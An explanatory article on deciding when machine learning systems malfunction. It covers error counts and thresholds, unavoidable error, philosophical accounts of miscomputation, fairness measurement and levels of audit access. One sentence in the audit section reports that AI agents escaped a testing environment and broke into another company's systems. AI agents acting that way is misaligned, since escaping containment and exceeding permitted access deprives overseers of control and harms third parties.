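# How to tell whether a machine learning system malfunctions: audits, error detection and claims of unfairness

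## How machine learning systems make errors, and how errors are counted

A machine learning system is a computer program that uses a rule derived from past cases by a training procedure, rather than one written by a programmer. People then apply the rule to new cases, such as loan applications, X-ray images or faces in a crowd. The system will get some of these cases wrong, and the people who build and buy such systems know this beforehand.

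It is hard to say when a machine learning system malfunctions, that is, when it fails to do what it is supposed to do. One wrong salary from a payroll program is enough to show a fault in the code, the data or the machine, but a machine learning system can produce a wrong output even when it is working properly. High average accuracy does not rule out a malfunction either, since a system can be right about nearly all the ordinary cases and wrong about the rare ones it exists to find. *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025) gives the example of software that classifies faces by gender from their visible traits. If it labels a man with feminine traits as female, it is wrong about him even though it is doing what its designers built it to do. If it labels him correctly, little in its training data justifies the answer.

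### From a training sample to a decision

In an invented example, a city uses a tool to screen benefit applications and flag those that look faulty. Buda and colleagues divide a system of this kind into a training sample, a training engine and a learned model. The training sample is a file of old applications. Each row holds the recorded features of one application, such as income, rent and household size, and a label, "faulty" or "sound", that a caseworker recorded after checking it. The training engine is an ordinary program that adjusts a mathematical rule until its outputs are as close as possible to the labels. *Fairness and Machine Learning*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the simple example of least squares, in which the program finds the rule r that minimizes the sum of (r(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², where xᵢ stands for the features of application i and yᵢ for its label, 1 if faulty and 0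 if sound. The result is the learned model, the input-output rule that the city applies to applications nobody has checked.

The learned model is an approximation, and rarely the only one available. Buda and colleagues point out that many models can do equally well on the same test and still give conflicting results for individual cases. One model might flag an applicant whom another model with the same overall performance would pass.

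The model usually returns a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the city flags an application as suspect. Ideally the score equals the share of faulty applications among all those with the same features. If a missed fault and a wrong flag are equally harmful, a threshold of one half gives the fewest errors, as Barocas and colleagues show. More generally, flagging an application with score p does, on average, (1 − p) times the harm of a wrong flag, and passing it does p times the harm of a missed fault. Flagging therefore does less harm when p exceeds the harm of a wrong flag divided by the sum of the two harms. A city that thinks a missed fault is four times as bad as a wrong flag should flag everything above one fifth.

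Face recognition software scores how alike two faces are, and this score is not a probability. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of the software that British police use to search custody photographs. In 3,513 searches, the person had a photograph in the database of about 180,000 images, and with no threshold the software ranked the right one first 3,510 times. Without a threshold, however, it also returns the nearest face for people who are not in the database. At a threshold of 0.9, the 3,914 searches for absent people produced no false matches, but the share of true matches found fell from 99.9% to 91.9%. At 0.8, searches for absent people produced false matches in 1.5% of cases for men and 3.8% for women.

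Setting a threshold thus means deciding which errors to accept, and institutions disagree about it. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for these custody searches after a 2024 review found more incorrect matches for some groups. The share of searches that returned a potential match dropped from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the higher threshold lasted only until the following month. The two percentages count right and wrong matches together, so they don't measure how many true matches the police lost. For cameras that scan passers-by live, the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* warns of the opposite mistake, in which users focus too closely on maximising a recognition measure and may get more false alerts than they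 can manage.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

The city's tool screens 1,000 applications from group A, of which 300 are faulty, and 1,000 from group B, of which 100 are faulty. It flags 300 applications in group A, 180 of them correctly, and 100 in group B, 60 of them correctly. If someone knew which of the 2,000 applications were faulty, which hardly ever happens in practice, they could sort the tool's decisions into these tables.

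| Group A | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Sound | 120 | 580 | 700 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

| Group B | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Sound | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a sound application that the tool flags, and a false negative is a faulty one that it lets through. The usual measures are all fractions based on these counts, and they differ mainly in their denominators.

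| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | faulty ÷ all | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Accuracy | right decisions ÷ all | 76% | 92% | 84% |
| Precision | faulty and flagged ÷ flagged | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | sound and flagged ÷ sound | 17.1% | 4.4% | 10% |
| False negative rate | faulty and not flagged ÷ faulty | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The same 120 false positives in group A make up 40% of the group's flagged applications and 17.1% of its sound applications. Both figures are correct, and a reader who sees "the error rate" without its denominator cannot tell which one is meant. Precision and the share of faulty applications caught are both 60% in this example only because the tool happens to flag as many applications in each group as are faulty, and in general the two differ.

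Accuracy is the measure people quote most readily, but it is a poor guide here. The tool classifies 1,680 of 2,000 cases correctly, or 84%. A rule that flags no applications would get 1,600 right, or 80%, because four in five applications are sound. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts for every individual that no fatal traffic accident will happen in the coming year. It is nearly always right but has no value for judging risk. Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistake a tool makes. A tool that flagged far fewer applications, only 80 of the 2,000, and was right about all of them would also score 84%, but it would miss 320 of the 400 faulty ones. Accuracy is also a poor way to compare groups. The tool's accuracy is 16 points higher in group B than in group A, although it finds the same share of the faulty applications in both, because group B contains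 more sound applications, most of which are easy to classify correctly.

When the property is rare, precision can be low even if the false positive rate is also low. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that live face recognition by London's Metropolitan Police produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were true. Precision was therefore 99.5%. The false positive rate was 0.0003%, which, with ten false alerts, implies about three million scanned faces. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces in a trial at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a page by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The false positive rate was again about 0.0003%, but precision was zero, though one alert is far too few to estimate precision from. The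 false positive rate depends on how the system treats people who are not on the police's list, while precision also depends on how many listed people walk past. Neither set of figures yields a false negative rate, because that requires knowing how many wanted people passed the cameras unnoticed.

### Errors that no model can avoid

The city's tool is wrong in 16% of cases, and some of those errors may be unavoidable. Suppose 100 applications agree in every feature the city records, and 30 of them are faulty. Any fixed rule has to treat them alike. It makes 30 mistakes if it passes them all and 70 if it flags them all, so it can't make fewer than 30.

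The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any rule could reach on a given kind of data. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, write it as the average of min(η, 1 − η) over all cases, where η is the probability that a case with those features has the property. For the 100 applications, η is 0.3. Cases add the most to the average when η is near one half and almost nothing when it is near 0 or 1.

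Predictions about people's lives seem to leave a lot of this error. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, followed up a contest in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict life outcomes, such as school grades at age 15. The contestants used 12,942 survey responses that an American study had collected between birth and age nine. The best model for grades reached an R² of 0.19, where 0 means doing no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families. One boy, whom they call Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. That term he had attended his online school from the basement, where he often played video games. A survey that ended at age nine could not have recorded this. In other cases the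 relevant fact already existed by then, but the survey had not covered it or had recorded it too coarsely.

The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of irreducible error and learning error. Irreducible error is the variance of outcomes among people whose recorded features are identical, and only changing the task can reduce it, for instance by adding features or choosing another outcome. Learning error is the squared distance between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for such people, and more training cases or a better method can reduce it. The R² of 0.19 does not by itself show how large each part was, though the failure of so many teams suggests that a better method alone would not have helped much.

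Learning error can persist even when every label is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a large body of text, leads to errors even if the text has none. There are exceptions, such as a model that always answers "I don't know", which is similar to the rule that flags nobody. The errors are easiest to see with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after that stage.

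Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to the word "irreducible". They argue that error is irreducible only relative to the information recorded. Better features or a better measurement of the outcome may remove it, and nobody can know how much would remain if researchers measured everything relevant perfectly. Lundberg and colleagues also tie irreducible error to the definition of the task, so the disagreement is partly about terminology. A city official who answers a complaint by saying that some errors are unavoidable should add "with these features". If a record of recent changes in working hours would separate the 30 faulty applications from the 70 sound ones, those 30 mistakes result from the city's choice of data.

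The official would also have trouble estimating the unavoidable error. One method is to have many people label each case and use the split in their answers to estimate η. Ushio and colleagues describe a well-known image collection for which the minimum error calculated this way was higher than an existing model's error rate, which is impossible for a true minimum. The labellers had worked from shrunken pictures, which made their answers less certain than the original labels. Estimates based on a model's own scores can also be too high, even if the scores are calibrated, meaning that, for example, 20% of cases with a score of 0.2 have the property. If every one of the city's 2,000 applications got a score of 0.2, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, since 20% of the applications are faulty. The formula would then give a minimum error of 20%, although the tool's error rate is already lower.

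### Wrong, malfunctioning, unfair

Suppose the tool flags a woman in group A, and a caseworker then finds her application sound. This proves that the flag was wrong, but not yet that the tool malfunctions, because four in ten flags are wrong even when the tool performs exactly as the tables describe.

Whether a system malfunctions depends on the standard it is held to, and the same numbers can meet one standard and fail another. The tool misses 40% of the faulty applications, so it fails if it was required to find three quarters of them but passes if it was required to find half. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that in the railway trial, the police had spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces by September 2026, with one false match and no arrests directly from face recognition. Those results would meet a requirement for few false alarms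 but not a requirement for arrests.

Anyone who claims that the tool is unfair has to compare how it treats different people and give a reason why the difference matters. Precision and the false negative rate are the same in both groups, but a sound application is almost four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The tables do not show which of these comparisons should count. Equal treatment does not prove quality either. The rule that flags nobody has a false positive rate of 0% and a false negative rate of 100% in both groups. Buda and colleagues give the example of a lender that refuses everyone, which people would intuitively call fair even though it is useless. Their opposite example is a home insurer that correctly charges more to people who live near a volcano, which they call unfair because it systematically disadvantages those people. Many people would think that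 price fair, and anyone who objects to it has to argue from something other than the insurer's errors.

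## Deciding what the system is supposed to do

The city's tool misses 40% of the faulty applications, and 40% of its flags are wrong. Anyone who calls this a malfunction has to say what the tool should have done instead, and that standard can come from several sources. The engineers may have intended the tool to flag applications like those that caseworkers marked as faulty in the past. The contract may require it to find half of the faulty applications. Caseworkers may need two flags in three to be right, because they have no time for more checks that find nothing. The law may forbid unjustified differences between groups. The city may also have chosen a reference distribution, a pattern of outputs it treats as correct, such as one flag for every five applications because one application in five is faulty.

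The tool finds 60% of the faulty applications, which satisfies the contract, but its precision of 60% is too low for the caseworkers. It flags 400 of the 2,000 applications, which matches the one in five in the reference distribution, although 160 of those flags are wrong. A lawyer would ask why it flags sound applications almost four times as often in group A as in group B.

No general definition settles which standard to use. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) consider three standards in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* and find each inadequate. "Fitness for a product's intended use" is incomplete because some intended uses are impossible. Meeting the vendor's claims is not enough, because a vendor can promise too little to solve the buyer's problem. Meeting the expectations of everyone concerned is too broad a standard, because it includes ethical complaints that have little to do with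 performance.

### Can software malfunction at all?

Many philosophers of technology start from the designer's intention. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) distinguishes two ways an artefact can depart from it. An artefact dysfunctions if it is less reliable or effective at its job than one can justifiably expect of its type. It misfunctions if it does its job but also has avoidable harmful side effects. For example, a film camera misfunctions if it takes good pictures but overheats and may burn the user.

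Both judgements depend on a comparison with similar artefacts. A cheap dart gun that often misses does not dysfunction if it hits as often as other guns of its type. A petrol car pollutes, but Floridi and colleagues do not count this as misfunction while no comparable car avoids it, and they expect the verdict to change as cleaner cars spread. They treat harmlessness as a constraint on how an artefact does its job. If a camera's job were instead defined as taking pictures without hurting anyone, the burning camera would simply fail at its job, but they argue that the list of harms to exclude would never end. The line between a side effect and a failure at the job is harder to draw for the city's tool. If its job is to find faulty applications, a wrong flag is a side effect, but if its job is to separate faulty applications from sound ones, the same flag is a failure at that job.

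Floridi and colleagues argue that a software token, meaning a particular copy of a program, can neither dysfunction nor misfunction. Suppose a programmer means to multiply x and y but writes x + y. Every copy adds, as the program as written should, so no copy is worse than any other. The mistake is in the design. If one copy gives a different answer because a memory chip has failed, the fault is in the hardware. A software type, meaning the program itself rather than a copy of it, can misfunction only in a limited sense, when it has a side effect that a comparable program lacks. Their example is a word processor that restarts whenever someone combines left-to-right and right-to-left text in a certain way. They attribute even that to an error of design or specification.

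De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reply that this argument depends on two assumptions. The first, "complete control", is that engineers determine through software everything the machine does. The second, "self-containedness", is that the software is a complete unit in itself. They reject the first because software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault in it, and the second because many other people and programs are now involved in creating and running it. Performance can therefore vary, often for the worse, without a design error or hardware failure.

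In December 2007, a graphics upgrade for the online game EVE Online deleted a Windows start-up file called boot.ini, and some computers could not start again (Thorsteinsson 2007, *About the boot.ini issue*). Floridi and colleagues blame the game's engineers, who had given one of their own files the same name. Buda and colleagues accept the criticism of the two assumptions, but they object that de Haas and Houkes end up blaming engineers at Microsoft instead, because Windows did not block the deletion.

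That objection concerns only one example, which is not enough to defend the original claim. Suppose the city's housing office starts recording weekly instead of monthly rents, and the tool, which was built for monthly figures, begins to flag the wrong people. The office followed its own rules, and the vendor built what the contract described. We could still call this a design error because nobody specified the unit, but then "design error" would cover anything that anyone might have foreseen. According to De Haas's own summary of the paper, there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why, and who could have anticipated it.

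### Faults and performance limits

Vehicle engineers recognise that a car can be dangerous without having a fault. The older ISO 26262 series of standards, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers malfunctioning behaviour caused by faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers using it assume that the intended function is safe and look for departures from it. A newer standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), covers "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in the specification or limits of performance that can make a car dangerous even when it has none of those faults. For example, a car may fail to perceive what is in front of it although every part works as built. According to ISO, such causes are particularly relevant to machine learning.

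It also concedes that these insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, which is close to what Floridi and colleagues would say. ISO separates the two because they need different measures. Engineers repair a fault, but they may handle an insufficiency by restricting where the function operates, changing what the system has to do, or monitoring it on the road. They also need to set an acceptable level of risk, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre derived from traffic statistics. ISO's later specification for AI in vehicles (2024) also lists insufficient outputs separately from systematic errors and random hardware errors.

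The distinction between a fault and a performance limit can mislead people in a dispute. The city's tool has a fault if an update makes it skip the income field, but it has reached a performance limit if it misses faulty applications because the city doesn't record recent changes in working hours. An official who says that the tool "is not malfunctioning" may mean only that nothing is broken, which can be true even when the tool finds far fewer faulty applications than the contract requires.

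### When the function is learned

When a programmer writes a plus sign by mistake, an investigator can compare the code with the intention and point to the wrong line. A learned model has no such line, because its engineers specify the training engine but the rule it produces depends on the training sample. Buda and colleagues conclude that the learned model has no functional specification of its own, and that investigators must judge it together with the sample and the engine that produced it. They sort the errors of the whole system into errors of design, prediction and justification.

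Errors of design are inconsistent or incomplete choices in the training sample or the training engine. An engineer might combine a measure of error that requires probabilities between 0 and 1 with a model that can output any positive number. In the city's data, two offices might use the label "faulty" for different things, or the file might include no self-employed applicants.

A prediction error is a mismatch between an output and the ground truth, the true answer for the case. Buda and colleagues call such errors inevitable and cite the No Free Lunch theorem, under which all classification methods do equally well on new cases when averaged over all possible datasets. That average includes datasets without any pattern, so little follows from the theorem about a tool for real benefit applications. The Bayes error is a better reason to expect mistakes. Some prediction errors are also very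 strange. In a well-known experiment, a good classifier labelled a picture of a panda as a gibbon with high confidence after the picture was changed in ways people could not see.

An error of justification occurs when the output is right for the wrong reason, as when a classifier tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Comparing outputs with the ground truth cannot reveal such errors, because the outputs are correct.

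The categories can overlap. If one model converts the text of an application into numbers and the city trains its tool on those numbers, a mistake by the first model is an error of prediction for that model and an error of design for the tool. Counting every error of prediction as a malfunction of the system would be too broad, because every machine learning system makes such errors and we could no longer use the complaint to tell a bad tool from a good one.

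### Standards that users set together

Buda and colleagues think this classification still gives too much weight to the people who develop and train a system. They add an account in which everyone involved with a system counts as a user, including designers, developers, policymakers and the people who receive its outputs. On this account, a system is correct if the ways all these users want to use it converge. The specification records this agreement and changes when the uses change.

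Manganini (2025), in *Bias and Miscomputation*, gives the example of two traffic lights at a crossing. The designer's rule is that at least one must always be red. A hardware defect keeps one light red a few seconds too long, so both are briefly red, and pedestrians discover that they can cross safely during the pause. More people start to do so, and the designer may eventually add the pause to the specification. An engineer concerned with drivers would see the original delay as a glitch, even though the lights were working well for pedestrians.

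Developers can also respond to a new use by prohibiting it. Buda and colleagues compare two uses that were not in the original specification. A retired man made pictures with the drawing tools in Excel, a spreadsheet program, and a student wrote the ILOVEYOU virus. Excel's developers improved the drawing tools, whereas the response to the virus was to block downloaded macros, small programs inside documents, by default. On this account, an unforeseen use becomes a miscomputation only if the specification explicitly forbids it.

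They define two further kinds of miscomputation for machine learning. An implementation miscomputation occurs when some part of the system carries out the designer's intention badly. They represent that intention by the ground truth when assessing accuracy and by an ideal unbiased distribution when assessing fairness. An instruction miscomputation occurs when the output conflicts with what the end user asked for or knows. For example, they asked an image generator for "a person holding a knife" and got cartoon-like male figures, none of them with a knife. The missing knife was an instruction miscomputation. The absence of women was an implementation miscomputation of fairness, and the cartoon style was one of accuracy. When they added "in the kitchen" to the prompt, the pictures became photographic again and showed the knife.

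The software that labels a man with feminine traits as female is a harder case, because whether the label counts as an error depends on what it is compared with. Suppose all the men in the training sample look masculine and all the women feminine. The correct label, "male", would then be surprising relative to the sample. "Female" is an error relative to the real population, and it occurs because the sample left such men out. Manganini imagines the software at the entrance to a workplace. A user who wants it to treat workers as fairly as possible will call the label an error, while a designer who only wanted to sort faces by visible traits can say the software works.

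These two people can both accept that the man is a man and that the software labelled him female, yet disagree about what the software is for. This dispute isn't a matter of taste, because the software's job depends on how it is used. If the label decides whether the door opens, the job involves more than sorting faces by visible traits, and whoever installed the software at that door is responsible for the whole job.

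### Why past behaviour cannot fix the standard

Manganini argues that we cannot avoid these disputes by inferring a system's function from what it does, using a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit both addition and "quaddition", a rule that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. For 68 + 57, addition gives 125 and quaddition gives 5. Kripke's sceptic says that no fact about the person, including anything they had in mind, determines which rule they meant.

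A computer raises the same problem. It produces a finite number of outputs before it wears out, and many different functions fit all of them. We can't dismiss some outputs as breakdowns without already knowing what the machine should do, since its designer might have wanted the wires to melt. A specification only moves the problem to the meaning of its words. The traffic-light rule contains the word "Red", and it is about red lights rather than green ones because of what its author meant by that word. If Kripke's sceptic is right, nothing in the author's mind fixes that meaning. Manganini concludes that if correctness depends on the designer's intention, it is indeterminate which function a computer carries out, however much evidence anyone collects. Following Kripke, who bases talk of meaning on agreement among speakers, she bases correctness on the convergence of users.

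For the city's tool, "flag faulty applications" and "flag applications that caseworkers would call faulty" are different functions, but they agree on every row of the training file because caseworkers supplied all the labels. Old rows therefore can't show which function the city wanted, however many there are. A complaint needs evidence from outside the tool's record, such as a contract, a statement by the city or an established practice. This conclusion requires no theory of the mind. The stronger conclusion depends on Kripke's premise, which Manganini adopts without defending it. If that premise undermines software specifications, it also undermines contracts and statutes, which people manage to apply.

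### A system that all its users accept

Even if correctness is convergence, a system that satisfies all its users can sometimes be criticised, because the definition of implementation miscomputation compares outputs with the ground truth and not with anyone's satisfaction. Suppose the vendor, the managers and the caseworkers all want a tool that finds 90% of the faulty applications, and all believe they have one, but the tool finds only 60%. They agree about the aim but are wrong about whether the tool achieves it, so a critic can fault the tool by their own standard.

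It is harder to say that a system malfunctions when its users know the error figures and don't mind. Raji and colleagues mention that New York's transit authority went ahead with a face recognition programme after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%. A critic of such a system can argue that more people should count as users. Benefit applicants never operate the city's tool, but its flags affect them, and lawmakers have their own requirements. If these people count, the uses no longer converge and nobody can call the tool correct. However, the account has no rule for deciding who counts as a user or whose requirement should prevail. And if everyone in this wider group also accepted the tool, a critic would have to appeal to a moral standard that does not depend on their agreement.

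### Measuring the distance from a reference

For practical use, Buda and colleagues suggest choosing a reference distribution, measuring how far the system's outputs are from it, and calling the result a miscomputation when the distance exceeds a threshold. BRIO, an open-source tool for detecting bias, works this way and needs only the system's inputs and outputs. *Evaluating AI fairness in credit scoring with the BRIO tool* (Coraglia, Genco and colleagues, 2024) describes comparing the system's behaviour with an ideal, and comparing its behaviour towards one group with its behaviour towards another.

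To compare an observed distribution Q with an ideal distribution P, BRIO starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of P(x) · log₂(P(x)/Q(x)) over all possible outputs x, which is zero if the two match. To compare two groups, BRIO can use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of each group's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the midpoint of their distributions and lies between 0 and 1. The city's tool flags 30% of group A and 10% of group B, so the midpoint is 20%. Group A's divergence from the midpoint is 0.041 and group B's is 0.053, which gives an average of 0.047. BRIO would report a possible violation at a threshold of 0.03 but not at 0.05.

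The user can set the threshold or let BRIO calculate it from the required strictness, the number of groups and their size. More groups or larger groups make the threshold stricter. BRIO can also repeat the comparison within subgroups, for instance by comparing men and women with similar finances, to see whether other features explain the difference.

Coraglia and colleagues tested a credit-scoring model they had built from 1,000 German credit records. They combined the results for gender, age and nationality into one risk value. Violations count for more in this value if they affect more people or exceed the threshold by more. For comparison, they calculated the same value for the defaults recorded in the data.

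| Calculated from | Gender | Age | Nationality | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded defaults | 0.00165 | 0.00617 | 0.01054 | 0.00566 |
| Model | 0.00226 | 0.00946 | 0.00720 | 0.00584 |

They called the model "sufficiently fair" because it added no significant bias to what was already in the data. The overall bias values for the model and the data differ by only 3%, but the model's value is 53% higher for age and 37% higher for gender. A 32% fall for nationality largely offsets these increases, but that figure is the least reliable because some nationality subgroups were empty. A gain for an older applicant or a foreign worker does not make up for a younger applicant's refusal.

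The verdict also depends on using the data as the reference. In the city's example, 30% of applications in group A and 10% in group B are faulty, and the tool flags the same shares. The data therefore have the same divergence as the tool, 0.047, so by this comparison the tool adds no unfairness, although it wrongly flags sound applications far more often in group A. If the reference were equal flagging rates instead, a tool that flagged a random fifth of each group would have a divergence of zero, but 80% of its flags would be wrong.

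### Systems that never worked

Raji and colleagues complained in 2022 that people debating AI often assumed the systems worked. They wrote that audits of hiring tools mostly checked compliance with the four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's, and rarely tested whether the tool could predict who would do the job well. One of their examples is MIDAS, which the state of Michigan used to look for unemployment benefit fraud and which falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. One of the people affected, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state cleared him only two years later.

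To show how systems fail, Raji and colleagues selected 283 cases, dating from 2012 to 2021, from a database of more than 800 that journalists had helped compile. They sorted the failures into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and failures of communication, such as exaggerated claims. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) later reproduced this classification in its discussion of general-purpose AI. Because they chose cases in which a failure had reportedly caused harm, their collection shows the variety of failures but not how common they are, and it provides little evidence of what newer systems can do.

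Impossible tasks are a problem for every standard based on what the designer or the users want. Raji and colleagues give the example of software that is supposed to detect criminality from a person's face, though there is no plausible connection between the two. If a vendor offered the city a tool for recognising dishonest applicants from their photographs, its purpose could be clear and all its users could agree on it, but no training sample or threshold would make it work. Raji and colleagues warn, though, that arguments against a whole task can rest on contested philosophical or moral grounds and be hard to use in practice, so it would help for a critic of such a tool to count its errors too.

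## Choosing the kind of audit and the access it needs

A charity that advises benefit applicants suspects that the city's tool flags sound applications from group A more often than those from group B. The charity can appeal to a legal standard, but its only evidence so far is the letters its clients bring in. It needs an audit, which is a planned examination of a system against a stated standard. The kind of audit it can get depends on who carries it out and what the city and the vendor let the auditor see.

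### Who carries out the audit

The city's own staff could review the system, or the city could hire an outside firm. The charity, a journalist or a regulator could also investigate without being hired by the city. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes auditors in this way, and also notes that an audit can examine past decisions or test a system on cases that have not yet come up.

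Internal reviewers have the easiest access and can find a fault before the tool is in use, but they work for the organisation they are judging, and outsiders may never learn what they found. A commissioned auditor is more independent, although the contract usually sets the scope, and an outside investigation can be tightly restricted. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation carried out after AI agents run by OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Three researchers conducted it in six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

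Independent auditors choose their own questions and can publish the answers, which can lead to improvements. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) mentions that vendors improved their face analysis software after an audit publicly named its disparities. However, independent auditors have less access to the system, especially if they don't tell the organisation that they are investigating it.

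### Field audits of landlords and employers

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the method used by independent auditors to audit studies, which economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a later version for jobs, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under randomly assigned names such as "Emily" or "Lakisha" and compare the replies. Other studies send actors to apply in person, but two actors always differ in more than race or gender, and the researchers' expectations may influence how the actors behave.

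These studies are deliberately simple because courts use them as evidence. They also deceive people and waste their time without their consent, which Sandvig and colleagues consider acceptable only when the question is important enough. Sandvig and colleagues point out that the housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, none of whom mattered much individually, whereas an audit of an algorithm usually targets one system. A program is easier to test in some ways, because an employer who knows about a test can hide their preferences and few employers would read a thousand résumés for a researcher, while a program can process them in minutes.

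In the early studies, researchers often collaborated with the affected communities. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) reports that scholars have argued the method later moved away from this. Auditors of the city's tool who never talk to applicants might measure flagging rates precisely without asking how long a flag delays someone's rent money.

### Techniques and their costs

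The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) compares the techniques available to a regulator. In a code review, auditors read the program or a plain-English description of it. This can show what the engineers set the training process to optimise, but large codebases are hard even for their own engineers to understand, and it is hard to tell from code how it affects people. The training code for a learned model also does not contain the rule the model ends up using. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of published audits, lists code auditing among the methods that deserve more attention.

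User surveys are a cheap way to find out what kinds of problems people have, but memories are unreliable and a survey can rarely show what caused a problem. Auditors can also collect outputs directly. They may write a program that reads a website's pages, which can stop working after a small change in layout, or use the provider's interface, which may not supply the data they need. Automated test accounts let auditors control an imaginary user's profile, but the results at best approximate what real users experience. Real users can pool their own data, which avoids this problem but requires a purpose-built collection tool for each platform.

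Most of these techniques suit a social media platform better than a benefits office. Benefits applicants get a letter rather than a page of results, and a charity that filed invented claims to test the tool might itself be accused of fraud. The charity's clients can still provide useful leads. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* notes that everyday users can find harms that audits overlook, although they sometimes reason from folk theories and often disagree. Their reports are better for deciding what to test than for estimating how often a problem occurs, since people with a complaint are more likely to come forward.

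### What each level of access can support

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines four kinds of access. Auditors with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how people built and use the system, such as training data, code, documents and internal test results.

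With access only to the tool's outputs, the charity could compare how often the tool flags each group and check whether changing one feature of an application changes the result. It could also show that a particular output was wrong, but for any claim about errors it would need the ground truth, which the outputs do not contain. It could not establish why the tool flagged someone or rule out failures it had not found. Letters from clients support even fewer conclusions, because the charity did not choose those cases and people whose applications went through have no reason to visit it.

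With scores, auditors can tell a bad threshold from a bad model. If most of the faulty applications the tool misses have scores just below the threshold, the city could catch them by lowering it. If their scores are near zero, the model doesn't separate them from sound applications, and no sensible threshold will help. Auditors who have both scores and the ground truth can also check calibration by group, meaning whether people with the same score are equally likely to have filed a faulty application whatever their group. A score alone doesn't show which features produced it.

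Auditors who have the model and its weights can run as many tests as they like and study how it reaches its outputs. This access gives them the best basis for claiming that an output is right for the wrong reason, as with the classifier that recognises wolves by the snow. They cannot tell from the weights whether the caseworkers' labels were correct or what the city wanted.

Training data can support a claim that the design was faulty, for example because it included no self-employed applicants, but it cannot establish how the finished tool behaves. Cen and Alur stress that any one of the training data, the training procedure or the model's architecture is compatible with many models, which may differ in accuracy and fairness.

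Documents and staff are the main source of evidence about what an organisation intended and knew. Sandvig and colleagues describe SABRE, American Airlines' flight reservation system, which also listed competitors' flights. Travel agents noticed that the first flight listed was often an American Airlines flight that was longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The evidence of intent came from the company's president, who told the US Congress that the airline had created the system to favour its own flights, so by the airline's own standard SABRE was not malfunctioning.

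Internal information can also reveal a bad objective. Around 2017, a formula for ranking Facebook posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. According to Cen and Alur, Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. They think an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the formula or drop it. But documents may be incomplete or out of date, so they cannot prove what a system does in use.

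### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, which only lets auditors submit inputs and observe outputs, is not enough for a rigorous audit. There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss rare failures. They also can't examine the parts of a system separately, such as a filter that blocks certain outputs. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its internal reasoning is biased. Explanations based only on varying the inputs often misidentify the cause of a decision and offer little help in fixing the system. Casper and colleagues also worry that a weak audit can do harm by making people trust a system without good reason.

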